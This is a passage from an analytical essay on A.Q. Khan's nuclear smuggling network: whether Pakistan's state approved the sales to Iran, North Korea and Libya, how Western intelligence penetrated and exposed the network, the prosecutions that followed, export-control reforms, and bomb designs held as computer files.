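The first sale to Iran looks unauthorised. Zia's aides said he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with Iran's requests but to give it nothing substantial. He wanted good relations with Iran without losing American military aid. Pakistani officials add that Zia, who promoted Sunni Islam, would not have armed Iran's Shia leadership. These sources may be biased by loyalty, but Iran's later actions fit their account. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions signed an agreement on peaceful cooperation, including training for at least six Iranians. Iran would hardly have gone to businessmen in Dubai that same year if Pakistan's government had been willing to supply centrifuge technology.

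Suspicion that the state approved Khan's sales centres on General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991. Beg favoured an alliance with Iran in what he called "strategic defiance" of the United States. Henry Rowen, a senior Pentagon official, has said Beg told him in 1990 that without adequate American support, Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran. Robert Oakley, then American ambassador, recalled Beg describing an understanding in 1991 under which Iran would get nuclear help in return for oil and conventional weapons. Beg has called Rowen's account a lie, but the two Americans' recollections are similar, and neither man had an obvious reason to invent his.

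Oakley also said that Beg agreed to drop the deal at Oakley's urging, and that Sharif and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan told Iran's president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, that Pakistan would not carry it out. By his account, the army chief tried to make nuclear help for Iran national policy, and the civilian leaders refused.

Benazir Bhutto, prime minister from 1988 to 1990 and again from 1993 to 1996, said that she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the military must have known about them. Two unnamed former officials supported her, saying that Rafsanjani asked her in 1989 to approve a deal Beg had started and that she refused. Beg answered that the civilians controlled Khan. This is hard to reconcile with Beg's refusal to give Bhutto access to KRL, where he told her briefings were "on a need to know basis". Bhutto's account is also open to some doubt, because two of her advisers reportedly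 encouraged Khan's meetings with Iranians, and she reportedly knew of nuclear discussions with Iran during both her terms.

One of those advisers was General Imtiaz Ali. In *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, Khan says that Imtiaz, who had died that year, asked him to give Iran drawings and components, "probably" with the approval of Bhutto and Beg. When Khan met Musharraf on 1 February 2004, he again blamed two dead aides of Bhutto. Musharraf reportedly produced letters, intercepted by the ISI, in which Khan advised the Iranians to name only people who had died. If that is accurate, Khan's claim about Imtiaz is very weak evidence, although Bhutto and Beg were alive when he named them in the letter.

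Khan's dates also conflict with the IAEA's. In statements that the Washington Post reported in 2010, he claimed that Beg had promised Iran several nuclear weapons in 1989 or 1990, and that the government later ordered him to send two old centrifuges and some drawings instead. Albright and Brannan point out that the IAEA dates his network's first help to 1987, before Beg led the army. They also doubt that Pakistan would have given away bombs when it had so little weapons-grade uranium. Khan then called the Post's report a "pack of lies", though it was based on a document he had written. Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran* (2009) reports that he had boasted in a 2009 television interview that he and other senior officials guided Iran to their suppliers.

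The known deliveries do not match Beg's years in command. Iran told the IAEA that it had no contact with the network between 1987 and mid-1993. Iran has misled inspectors before and may have omitted something, but the larger shipments certainly began in 1994, after Beg had left. By then Pakistan and Iran were backing opposite sides in Afghanistan, and Abbas thinks that the military did not approve these later transfers. According to Breivik and Toft, Beg has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges and assured him that they were too outdated to help Iran much in the short run. This is good evidence that a very senior officer knew about the transfer and did not object, but not that he ordered it.

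The sums also suggest that Khan's business was separate from the talks between governments. Beg and others mentioned Iranian offers of $4 billion or more, but the known payments to Khan's network were about $3 million each, less than a thousandth of that. Such payments were too small to matter to a state with a defence budget of about $3 billion a year, so raising money for the military is an unlikely motive. Khan's offer to Iraq also does not fit Beg's strategy, because Khan made it while Beg was courting Iran.

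### North Korea

Albright and Hinderstein think that, of the three known customers, Pakistan's government most likely knew about or approved the sales to North Korea. Pakistan needed ballistic missiles because India was developing them and the United States had stopped delivery of F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had bought and could have used to carry nuclear weapons. European firms would not sell missile technology, but North Korea had the No-dong missile, which could reach targets about 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres away.

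Pakistani officials viewed a North Korean missile prototype in 1992. Bhutto secured an agreement on missile technology during a state visit in December 1993, and the two countries apparently settled a deal for 12 to 25 missiles in November 1995. Khan was the official channel because KRL was responsible for Pakistan's liquid-fuelled missiles. He therefore had permission to deal with the North Koreans, but whether he also had permission to give them centrifuges is disputed.

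Many observers think the centrifuges paid for the missiles. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean official who defected, said the two governments agreed to such an exchange in the summer of 1996. According to Pollack, Khan later admitted sending centrifuges as partial payment. This account differs from the one in Khan's letter to his wife, which describes a bribe and names the general as Karamat. Karamat told Fox News that the accusation was "preposterous, false and a malicious fabrication".

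Pakistan has always said it paid $210 million in cash for the missiles and the technology to make them. Sceptics say it could not have afforded this in 1996, when its foreign reserves covered only three weeks of imports. But Pakistan imported $819 million worth of arms in 1995–96, so it could probably have found the money for a weapon it badly wanted. The price is also plausible, because at $6 million each, the reported price of a longer-range North Korean missile, 25 No-dongs would have cost $150 million, leaving $60 million for the technology. Pakistan's ability to pay does not prove that it did, but it removes the main reason to think it must have bartered. Clary has suggested that enrichment technology was more likely exchanged for help with plutonium, because Pakistan already had better missiles from China.

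People often cite satellite photographs of Pakistani transport planes in North Korea as proof of state involvement. The air force, or charter companies connected with it, probably carried some of the centrifuge equipment. But the same planes were collecting missiles and other weapons under an authorised and very secret trade, so Khan could have added crates to a legitimate flight. He gave Henderson what he said was a letter from a North Korean official, which mentions an air force Boeing sent to North Korea. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2011) noted that the plane suggests some military cooperation, but also that the letter praises Khan's "important work", and asked whether the letter was real.

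In 2000 the ISI raided a plane that KRL had chartered to fly to North Korea, after a foreign tip that it carried irregular cargo for Khan. The searchers found nothing, apparently because someone had warned him. The raid is evidence against the whole state having agreed to the dealings, unless the ISI carried it out only to satisfy the Americans. It also suggests that nobody routinely searched Khan's cargo and that he had an ally among those who knew about the raid. A Pakistani inquiry into the North Korean dealings found large sums in the personal accounts of several KRL scientists. The government accepted that the money might have come from North Korea but insisted that the scientists had acted as individuals.

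Pakistan had probably traded centrifuge technology before. Khan's letter describes a 15-year exchange with China, in which Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of equipment for a centrifuge plant and China supplied bomb drawings, 50 kilograms of enriched uranium and UF6. American officials also believed the two countries had made some trade of this kind. An exchange on that scale would almost certainly have needed government approval, so the idea of paying North Korea in centrifuges would not have been new to Pakistan's leaders. The ISI report that Pakistan circulated to foreign intelligence agencies leaves out China and North Korea, the two relationships in which the state was most involved. The omission is some evidence that the government had something to hide.

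The army dominated nuclear policy and wanted North Korea's missiles, so it is hard to believe that none of its leaders knew what else was passing between KRL and North Korea. Abbas concludes that the state itself arranged a barter in 1994, but that Khan made the transfers of the late 1990s on his own initiative. No order or contract has been published, so it is safer to conclude that officials knew of the transfers than that they ordered them.

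### Libya

Pakistan had no comparable reason to arm Libya. Muammar Gaddafi, a friend of Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had helped pay for Pakistan's programme in the 1970s. Relations soured after Zia had Bhutto hanged in 1979 and did not recover until 2000, three years after the centrifuge deal. Unlike North Korea, which had missiles to trade, Libya could offer only money, about $100 million in all. After September 2001 Pakistan was an American ally again and would have been risking that alliance for a small sum.

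The way the network filled the order also suggests that Khan was hiding it from his own government. He had the centrifuges made abroad because, as Albright told Pollack, making 10,000 of them in KRL's workshops "would have been noticed". An official programme could have used those workshops. The network also gave Libya bomb documents in a shopping bag from an Islamabad shop, which would be a careless way for a government to transfer one of its most important secrets.

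Some of the goods, including the first centrifuges and the two sample P-2s, came from Pakistan's own plant. Khan was still running KRL then and could have released surplus machines himself, with the help of a few subordinates. If the UF6 was flown from Pakistan, as the Malaysian police reported, that is harder for the government to explain.

Khan's own papers, perhaps unintentionally, support the view that he sold to Libya on his own account. In a letter to his wife, he named a general behind the Iranian deal and another behind the North Korean one. He included Libya among the "dirty" things he had been made to do, but without naming anyone who ordered the sale. In his written confession, he suggested that any drawings of his in Libya must have come from Tahir, Tahir's uncle or old suppliers. He was trying hard to share the blame, so he would surely have named any senior officer who had approved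 his largest sale.

At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, KRL staff handed out brochures for nuclear-related equipment and said that the government had approved everything for export. Pakistani intelligence denied that the brochures were authentic, but Breivik and Toft find this unconvincing because the government had itself advertised nuclear exports. The brochures show that officials tolerated open advertising of nuclear-related equipment, but not that anyone had approved a secret enrichment plant for Libya. Even so, a customer could easily have taken them as a sign that Khan spoke for Pakistan.

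### Why removing Khan did not stop the sales

In autumn 2000 the ISI reported that Khan was planning a secret flight with "refuelling stops both ways" at Zahedan, an Iranian city known for smuggling. New rules required him to get approval for foreign travel, and he refused to explain the trip. This apparently persuaded Musharraf to let Khan's contract as head of KRL expire in March 2001. Officials later gave corruption as the reason, and a report for the US Congress attributed the decision to American pressure. The government publicly presented the change as a promotion, making Khan a special adviser with the rank of minister.

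By the time the change took away Khan's control of the laboratory, he no longer needed it very much. Tahir and workshops outside Pakistan were handling the Libyan order, and Khan moved his base to Dubai. The network already had the drawings, and a new director at KRL could not get them back. Similarly, removing an engineer's access to a model's weights would not recover copies the engineer had already made. Khan also kept loyal subordinates at KRL, and in 2002 several senior staff travelled with him to Mali and elsewhere in Africa.

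Musharraf could have had Khan questioned about his foreign business in 2001 or kept him from travelling, but he chose not to confront him. Pollack writes that Musharraf considered the problem solved. Taking the laboratory away from Khan was a reasonable response if Musharraf believed he was dealing with a corrupt and disobedient manager, but a very poor one if he suspected Khan of selling centrifuges, because it left Khan free to continue. Khan still held the adviser's post in late 2003, when the ISI intercepted letters to Iran in which he predicted that he would soon be back in business.

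## How the network was discovered and broken up

When Musharraf removed Khan from KRL in March 2001, British and American intelligence had had evidence for about a year that Khan was supplying centrifuge equipment to Libya. They watched him for another two and a half years before acting. The network made its first known offer, to Iran, in 1987, so the agencies took about 13 years to recognise that Khan was running an export business, and about 16 years passed before they seized one of its cargoes and he confessed.

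### Suspicion without action

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch minister responsible for the Khan case in 1975, said 30 years later that the Netherlands had twice held back from acting against Khan because the CIA asked it to. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), American officials told him in 1975 that blocking Khan's access to Urenco would be enough. When he raised the matter again as prime minister in the mid-1980s, the CIA had watched Khan for ten years without an obvious breakthrough but still wanted the Dutch to leave him alone. Rediff (2005) quotes him summarizing the American request as "do not arrest that man; just let him go ahead."

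Lubbers had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and Rediff reported that the US State Department declined to comment on his claim. Breivik and Toft also write that American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan. But they think Dutch intelligence was monitoring him from the early 1970s, which does not fit well with a British government file summarised in Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021). The file dates the first concerns to 1975 and indicates that nobody grasped how serious the case was until 1979. It also records that Khan had asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings. One photographer, Frits Veerman, says he warned his superiors in 1975 and that Dutch officials told him not to take his suspicions to the press.

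If Lubbers is right, the 1975 decision may have helped Pakistan get the bomb, but nobody who made it could have foreseen the sales to Iran or Libya. The later request is harder to defend in hindsight, because it came only about a year before the network's first known sale.

The United States and Britain began finding Pakistan's secret purchasing organisations in late 1978 and ran a diplomatic campaign to stop the purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The United States also cut off aid to Pakistan in 1977 and 1979, but waived these sanctions from 1981 to 1989 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. During the waivers, American officials knew about the weapons programme. A 1983 State Department memorandum described its use of stolen European technology, and Breivik and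 Toft note that authorities had already investigated or convicted most of the middlemen who would later sell abroad.

Warnings about exports followed in the 1990s. In 1990 General Beg allegedly said that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran. The first Bush administration did little to follow up on the remark and apparently did not pass it on to the Clinton administration. Albright has said that American intelligence agencies believed in the early 1990s that Pakistan had given Iran drawings and machine tools, but the agencies lacked the proof to win political support for acting. In 1995 the Iraqi papers describing Khan's offer came to light.

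"We were very slow," said James Lawler, who ran CIA operations against the network, in an interview reported in ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025). The CIA took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but did not imagine that he would start supplying other countries. Lawler blames limited resources and competing crises, including Afghanistan. He is proud of the operation and defends it, but here he admits a failure by his own agency, and the missed warnings support his account.

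### Getting inside

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, saw only occasional clues in the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales. By April 2000 it had evidence linking him to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. That September it noted that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts. In March 2002 it concluded that Khan had moved his base out of Pakistan, controlled the business through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia. By July it thought his network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

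A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman later reviewed the record of American intelligence agencies on Libya. Its *Case Study* (2005) found that by 2000 the agencies knew of centrifuge shipments from Khan's network to Libya. They later discovered that the network had also supplied Libya with a weapon design.

Most details of how they learned this are still secret. In Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), Lawler says he received authority in the mid-1990s to "penetrate and sabotage" the networks that bought nuclear equipment. He says no more than ten people at headquarters worked on the operation. His teams set up front companies that looked like ordinary suppliers and waited for the buyers to come to them. This method was well suited to the Khan network, which had to buy materials and machines from outsiders and could not easily tell a greedy supplier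 from a fake one.

The CIA also recruited the Tinners, the Swiss family that handled the engineering at the Malaysian factory SCOPE. Accounts differ on when this happened. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies says NYT* cites a New York Times report that the agency recruited Urs Tinner in 2000 and that he later persuaded his father and brother to join him. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, the introduction to an interview with the journalist Douglas Frantz, describes how an agent called "Mad Dog" (Lawler's nickname) recruited a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail.

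In a Swiss court in 2012, the father, Friedrich, said instead that he had made the first contact himself and brought in his sons. The court heard of a $1 million contract, dated 18 June 2003, with a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Urs did not contradict his father.

The date matters because Urs started work at SCOPE in April 2002. If the CIA recruited him in 2000, one of its own sources spent more than a year helping to make Libya's centrifuge parts. If it recruited the family only in June 2003, it must have had other sources for what it knew in 2000. The Tinners gave the later date even though an earlier one might have won them more credit from the judges, which counts in favour of their version. But the later date also spared the CIA from explaining why it was paying people who were still supplying Libya.

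There are also several claims of sabotage. Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA* reports that Urs Tinner told Swiss television he had altered enrichment equipment so that it would fail on first use. Lawler says the CIA made sure that "things would constantly break and not work". Nobody has published evidence of how much difference any sabotage made. Libya's L-2s lacked rotors, so they could not have run anyway, and Iran was already complaining about defective machines in the 1990s, before anyone is said to have recruited Urs.

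### Uranium dust in Iran

In August 2002, an opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz but did not identify Iran's supplier. Inspectors then traced the supplier largely by testing particles of uranium, which cling to equipment that has held uranium gas. A laboratory can measure how enriched the particles are.

In June 2003 the IAEA (2003) told Iran that samples from the pilot plant at Natanz contained highly enriched uranium. Samples taken that August at the Kalaye Electric Company contained particles of highly enriched and low-enriched uranium, according to an agency report in the FAS archive. Iran maintained that its own centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent uranium-235 and said the particles came from contaminated imported parts. If true, this meant Iran had not secretly made highly enriched uranium, but to make the claim it had to admit that it had a foreign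 supplier.

The IAEA checked this by taking samples in another country, where the network had stored the parts before shipping them to Iran. In August 2005 a senior Western diplomat said the agency's tests had traced the highly enriched uranium to imported equipment, which supported Iran's account that the parts came from Pakistan (AP's *Nuclear agency tests support Iranian claims*). According to the IAEA, Iran did not show inspectors the network's handwritten 1987 offer until January 2005.

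The United States was therefore probably wrong to accuse Iran of making this uranium itself, at least for the particles tested. The tests also provided physical evidence of the supply chain, and this evidence did not depend on a CIA informant or on anything Khan said.

### The BBC China

By January 2003 the JIC was worried about how far Libya might get with the network's help. British and American agencies had postponed action to learn more about the network and its other customers. In the autumn they found out that centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya aboard the BBC China.

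Khan would know he had been exposed once the cargo was seized, so President George W. Bush and CIA director George Tenet approached Musharraf first. According to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), Bush met Musharraf in New York on 24 September 2003 and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. At that meeting, Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan had sold Pakistan's secrets. Tenet presented the sales as a betrayal of Pakistan because Khan was a national hero whom Musharraf might otherwise have protected.

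In Tobey's version, which relies heavily on Tenet's memoir, Musharraf replied, "Thank you George, I will take care of this." In Lawler's version, Musharraf said he was going to kill Khan. Musharraf may have said both, but Tenet was in the room, and Lawler does not say he was there.

On 3 October, with German and Italian consent, the ship went to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers listed on the manifest as "used machine parts". Lawler has spoken of hundreds of thousands of components, but that is many times the number on the Malaysian police list, and his memory is not a good source for quantities.

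Investigators traced the cargo to its manufacturer, SCOPE. The network had used false paperwork and repackaged the parts in Dubai, but the Malaysian police said that the parts had reportedly still travelled in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. In November, Britain and the United States asked Malaysia to investigate the factory.

Musharraf did not arrest Khan at once. The American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, brought Musharraf stronger evidence on 6 October. Libya's renunciation in December made it much harder for Pakistan to keep the matter quiet, because Libya was telling foreign governments what it had bought and from whom. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2006), Corera called the renunciation the most important event in Khan's downfall. At the end of January 2004 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, telephoned Musharraf and told him that the United States would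 go public within a few weeks and that this was his chance to deal with Khan. Khan confessed on 4 February.

### Did the seizure change Libya's mind?

Libya had made the first move more than six months before the BBC China reached Taranto, although American officials had reason to credit their own pressure. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2004 that Gaddafi "decided he was going to come clean" once Bush had made his position look dangerous (The Washington Times, 2004).

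In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Gaddafi's son Saif and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, approached the British about Libya's weapons programmes and asked them to involve the Americans. Libya needed foreign investment for its oil industry and had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s. The former American diplomat Martin Indyk has written that in secret talks in 1999 Libya offered to give up its weapons programmes. The 2003 approach came before both the seizure and Saddam Hussein's defeat, so it could not have been a response to either, but fear of an American attack may still have contributed to it.

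The talks stalled over verification. According to Tobey, Kusa suggested in April that Libya would eliminate its programmes, but he did not mention verification. A meeting in May ended in disappointment, and another in August brought no progress on inspections. Gaddafi met the CIA's negotiator, Stephen Kappes, in early September and grew angry at the idea of inspections, though he said "visits" by experts might be acceptable. Meanwhile, centrifuge parts were still on their way to Libya.

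On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment earlier. They also agreed to a visit by American and British experts, which began on 19 October. The talks had gone months without agreement on inspections, so the timing is good evidence that the seizure made a difference.

The experts ended their first visit on 29 October convinced that the Libyans were still hiding things, above all in the nuclear programme. Kappes and his British colleague presented more intelligence in late November. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and disclosed the bomb documents. It still tried to avoid a clear public statement. The announcement came on 19 December, after six hours of talks in London on 16 December, a telephone call from Tony Blair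 to Gaddafi and several drafts. The capture of Saddam Hussein on 13 December may have added to the pressure, but Libya had already made its main nuclear admissions.

The Robb–Silberman commission called the evidence from the BBC China "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes. It also thought that Libya's slow progress towards a bomb may have made the programme easier to abandon. The dates support a narrower claim than Feith's. Libya had decided to negotiate before the seizure and might have given up some of its weapons without it, but the seizure probably persuaded Gaddafi that he could not keep the centrifuges secret during the talks.

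A later discovery supports this reading. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new Libyan government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. Tobey presumes that American intelligence did not know about them. Gaddafi seems to have been most open about the programmes he thought the other side already had evidence of.

### Watching or acting

Tenet defended the long wait by arguing that if the CIA acted on its first small piece of evidence, it would remove only the top of the network and the rest would rebuild it. The Libyan order survived Khan's loss of KRL, which supports this argument. An arrest in 2000 might have stopped Khan but left investigators without the names they needed to find SCOPE or the plant in South Africa.

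Frantz takes the opposite view, arguing that the CIA did a brilliant job of getting sources inside the network but then failed to act, WHYY reports. Between April 2000, by which time the JIC had linked Khan to Libya, and October 2003, Libya received the bomb documents and almost everything it ever got for the L-2 plant. The agencies may not have known about each delivery in time to stop it, but the CIA's belief that it was watching Khan too closely for him to do much harm looks optimistic. Even the search of the BBC China missed some of the parts on board.

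The delay was riskier than it looks in hindsight, because the people who decided to wait did not know that Libya would never assemble a working plant from these goods. American analysts estimated in 1999 that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, and in 2001 they revised that to as early as 2007. By the later estimate, Libya might have been only four years from a bomb when the BBC China was stopped. The Robb–Silberman commission traced part of the error to the analysts' habit of treating the purchase of equipment as proof that the buyer could use it.

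No decision made in 2000 could have prevented Iran's known purchases from the network, which all took place between 1987 and 1997. The damaging delay came earlier, when governments were watching Khan as a buyer and did not realise that he had become a seller. Lubbers's account suggests that ten years of this surveillance had yielded little by 1986. Waiting is much easier to justify when an agency has someone inside the network and a deadline for acting, and the CIA apparently had neither in the 1980s.

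The case for waiting also depends on the agencies using what they learned to dismantle the whole network, which they did only in part. They obtained enough evidence to end the Libyan order and expose Khan, but they never learned who the supposed fourth customer was or what happened to all the missing goods. Most of the people they identified remained free.

Physical evidence played a large part in every exposure. The agencies could wait for a ship because the order had so many parts, and inspectors could test the dust on old centrifuges. A sale of copied model weights would leave neither a shipment nor dust, so investigators would depend much more on insiders and on buyers who talked.

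### What happened to the participants

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. Authorities in eight countries had charged about 15 by early 2007, according to Breivik and Toft, and few of those charged spent long in prison.

After his pardon, Khan spent several years under house arrest, and he died in October 2021 aged 85. Pakistan questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees but prosecuted none. It also refused to let foreign investigators interview Khan, though it allowed the IAEA to submit written questions. The Arms Control Association reported that American legislators were still complaining about the lack of access five years after his confession.

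Tahir spent four years in detention in Malaysia under an internal security law. Early reports that he was free by 2005 were wrong. Malaysia never charged him and did not prosecute SCOPE or its directors. Gotthard Lerch, who was responsible for Libya's gas-handling plant, was sentenced to five and a half years in Germany and served two, one of them while awaiting extradition from Switzerland. In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges received sentences of up to 18 years, but the court suspended them on conditions, and the two men served most of their punishment under house arrest.

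The Tinners pleaded guilty in September 2012 to helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Urs received a sentence of a little over four years and Marco a shorter one, each equal to the time he had already spent in custody. Their father, Friedrich, received two years' probation. The sons had spent longer behind bars than most of the people they helped to expose. The judges accepted the plea bargain reluctantly. They thought Friedrich, the ringleader, deserved a longer sentence, and that the family had worked for the CIA mainly for money and to escape punishment.

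At the trial, the judges presented evidence that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir. That is roughly as much as all the other known payments to suppliers on the Libyan order combined, although some of it may have been for other work. The brothers and their father said they were poor, but the judges doubted it.

Sentences were short for several reasons. Many suppliers had broken no law, or prosecutors could not prove that they had done so knowingly. *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers* (Wagner, 2025) describes how the Swiss government approved one company's exports of enrichment components because Swiss rules banned only complete centrifuges. Evidence was scattered across many countries whose investigators cooperated little. Pakistan and Malaysia also had political reasons to avoid public trials.

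The intelligence operation that exposed the network also made its members harder to prosecute. The United States gave the Swiss court no legal assistance, and Swiss ministers, under American pressure, had most of the evidence destroyed. A full trial might have collapsed or revealed what the CIA had done in Switzerland, so the plea bargain suited almost everyone. An agency that infiltrates a network by using criminals as sources will often have to protect them afterwards.

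Albright and Rietz nevertheless see the Swiss conviction as a strong deterrent, which is hard to reconcile with their own observation that most of the alleged criminals "have hardly suffered adequate punishments". An engineer who compared the Tinners' earnings with their sentences might well conclude that the risk was worth taking.

### The new rules

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which Bush announced in May 2003, is a voluntary arrangement for stopping illicit weapons shipments. Participants agree to use their existing legal powers, as the PSI creates no new ones. They also agree to name officials whom other governments can contact and to practise interceptions together. More than 100 states have since endorsed it, though China and Pakistan have not.

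Condoleezza Rice cited the seizure of the BBC China as proof that the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) worked. Tenet wrote that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with that program", yet Kappes, his own officer, said that the PSI was the reason they could bring the ship into harbour. Tobey sensibly takes a middle position, arguing that the seizure would almost certainly have happened anyway but was easier because Germany and Italy had already joined. Before the PSI, he writes, American officials had too often tracked cargo that moved faster than they could negotiate. The initiative can shorten that delay, but officials still need intelligence on which ship to stop.

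UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, addresses the gap that had let SCOPE export centrifuge parts without a licence. It requires every state to secure weapons-related materials, make it a crime for private actors to spread weapons of mass destruction, and enforce effective export controls. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, it binds all UN members, including those that never signed the NPT.

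The resolution has probably helped change laws. The United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia passed one in 2010, so the network's main transit point and its best-known factory would now fall under much stricter rules. It is less clear whether states enforce such laws. The resolution lets each government decide what counts as effective, and the committee that monitors it relies heavily on governments' own reports. Iran and North Korea also continued to expand their enrichment programmes after 2004.

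Pakistan's reforms began before Khan's exposure. In 2000 it created a National Command Authority to control its nuclear forces, with the Strategic Plans Division as its secretariat, and the new structure gradually took away Khan's independence at KRL. A September 2004 law made unauthorised nuclear exports punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Pakistan later added a licensing office and a programme to screen staff in sensitive jobs. These measures address the failures that helped Khan, whose guards reported to him and whose cargo nobody inspected, but they are less useful against a sale that the country's leaders want to make.

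Pakistan still buys goods secretly. In January 2020 American prosecutors charged five men with using a front company in Rawalpindi to obtain American goods for PAEC and another state organisation. Khan's exports grew out of this kind of buying, but the charges did not allege any resale.

No sale from Pakistan comparable to Khan's has come to light since 2004. Khan's exports took about 16 years to become public, so a similar network that started in 2005 would probably have surfaced by now, but one that started in 2015 might still be hidden.

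## State weapons secrets held as computer files

Besides centrifuges, members of the Khan network had instructions for making nuclear weapons, many stored as computer files. Files are harder to stop than centrifuge parts because they can cross a border without a shipment for a navy to intercept. Investigators found some of the files but have never established who else had copies.

### The bomb designs

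The bomb documents that reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002 were for an older design. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008) describes them as a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a missile warhead that China tested in 1966. Pakistan had acquired the design from China in the early 1980s, which fits Khan's own account of trading centrifuge equipment for Chinese bomb drawings. Albright thinks the design suited the network because nothing in it pointed obviously to Pakistan, and because offering it could persuade a customer to buy the more expensive centrifuges. Libya gave up the papers in December 2003, and they went to Washington under IAEA seal.

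A second set of designs turned up in Switzerland, where in 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers and papers from the Tinners, the family that had handled the engineering at SCOPE. The encrypted computer files came to more than 1,000 megabytes and included designs for nuclear weapons that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya. Iran and North Korea had both struggled to build a warhead small enough for their missiles, and Albright points out that these weapons would have fitted.

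Switzerland had no nuclear weapons experts, so in 2006 it asked the IAEA for help. The agency looked at the designs and told the Swiss to contact the United States or the five recognised nuclear-weapon states together. The American government then asked for the files.

On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet decided to destroy the files. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that President Pascal Couchepin did not announce this until 23 May 2008. Couchepin said the files included nuclear weapon designs, centrifuge blueprints and plans for missile delivery systems, and that the government had wanted to keep them away from terrorists. The IAEA supervised the destruction.

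A diplomat who knew the investigation did not believe the official reason for destroying the files. Swiss banks protected hundreds of thousands of numbered accounts, the diplomat said, so the country could surely "guard a few CDs". The diplomat suspected that ministers wanted to erase evidence of the Tinners' work for Western intelligence, and the government had blocked an investigation into that work three months before it decided to destroy the files. But the government could have acted both because it was nervous about holding bomb designs and because it was embarrassed by what else the files might show.

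### Who else had the files

Investigators could count centrifuges and test the uranium dust on them. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge components, and tests on them helped confirm that the enriched uranium on Libya's equipment had come from abroad.

Older kinds of documents gave inspectors more evidence than computer files do. In the 1980s Libya obtained designs for several other nuclear plants on microfiche, through an intermediary outside the Khan network. The numbers on the two storage boxes were not consecutive, so the IAEA suspected that other boxes were missing. It also identified some of the engineering companies behind the drawings and interviewed engineers who had worked on them. The engineers had known that the work was secret and that the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. Copying a computer file leaves the original complete and in place,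 so there is no gap for an inspector to notice.

In its September 2008 report on Libya, the agency added an unusual general warning that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". By then the agency had seen the Swiss files and interviewed members of the network.

There is strong evidence that the network possessed advanced weapon designs. Couchepin publicly confirmed that the Tinners' files contained such designs. The IAEA did not name the Tinners in its report, but it wrote that members of the network had access to substantial information on making a nuclear weapon, some of it on computers.

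It is less certain that the designs were Pakistani. Albright writes that Pakistani officials were shocked when a senior IAEA official told them about the designs, because they realised the designs had to come from their own arsenal. In public, Pakistan's foreign ministry said that no foreigner had access to the country's nuclear designs. The ministry had good reason to deny it, and Albright's version is more plausible, but it rests on private conversations. Nobody has published a comparison of the files with a known Pakistani weapon.

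Other people probably had copies too. According to Crail, investigators had reportedly found the same design on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the files, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. The Tinners refused to tell the Swiss where any further copies might be.

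The evidence of a sale is much weaker. Albright asks why the Tinners would have had the designs unless they had sold them for Khan or meant to. That suspicion is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Khan had lost his laboratory in 2001 and did not trust his own government, so he may have wanted copies kept abroad as a reserve or as protection. The Tinners may have kept them to bargain with, though it would then be odd that they apparently never mentioned them to the CIA, which was paying them at the time. No one has identified a buyer for the advanced designs or established whether Iran or North Korea received them.

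Destroying the Swiss files removed only one set of copies. It may also have destroyed clues to when the Tinners got the designs and whether they passed them on. Albright expected that the United States had received at least part of the material before it was destroyed, so American agencies may still have those clues. The public does not have them, and Khan took advantage of this by saying, within a week of the announcement, that the destroyed documents would have gone a long way towards proving his innocence.

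### An executive who sold hacking tools

Peter Williams, an Australian, sold state weapons secrets without a network. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits. These are programs that use flaws in software to break into phones and computers. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Trenchant sells its tools to the intelligence agencies of the United States and a few close allies.

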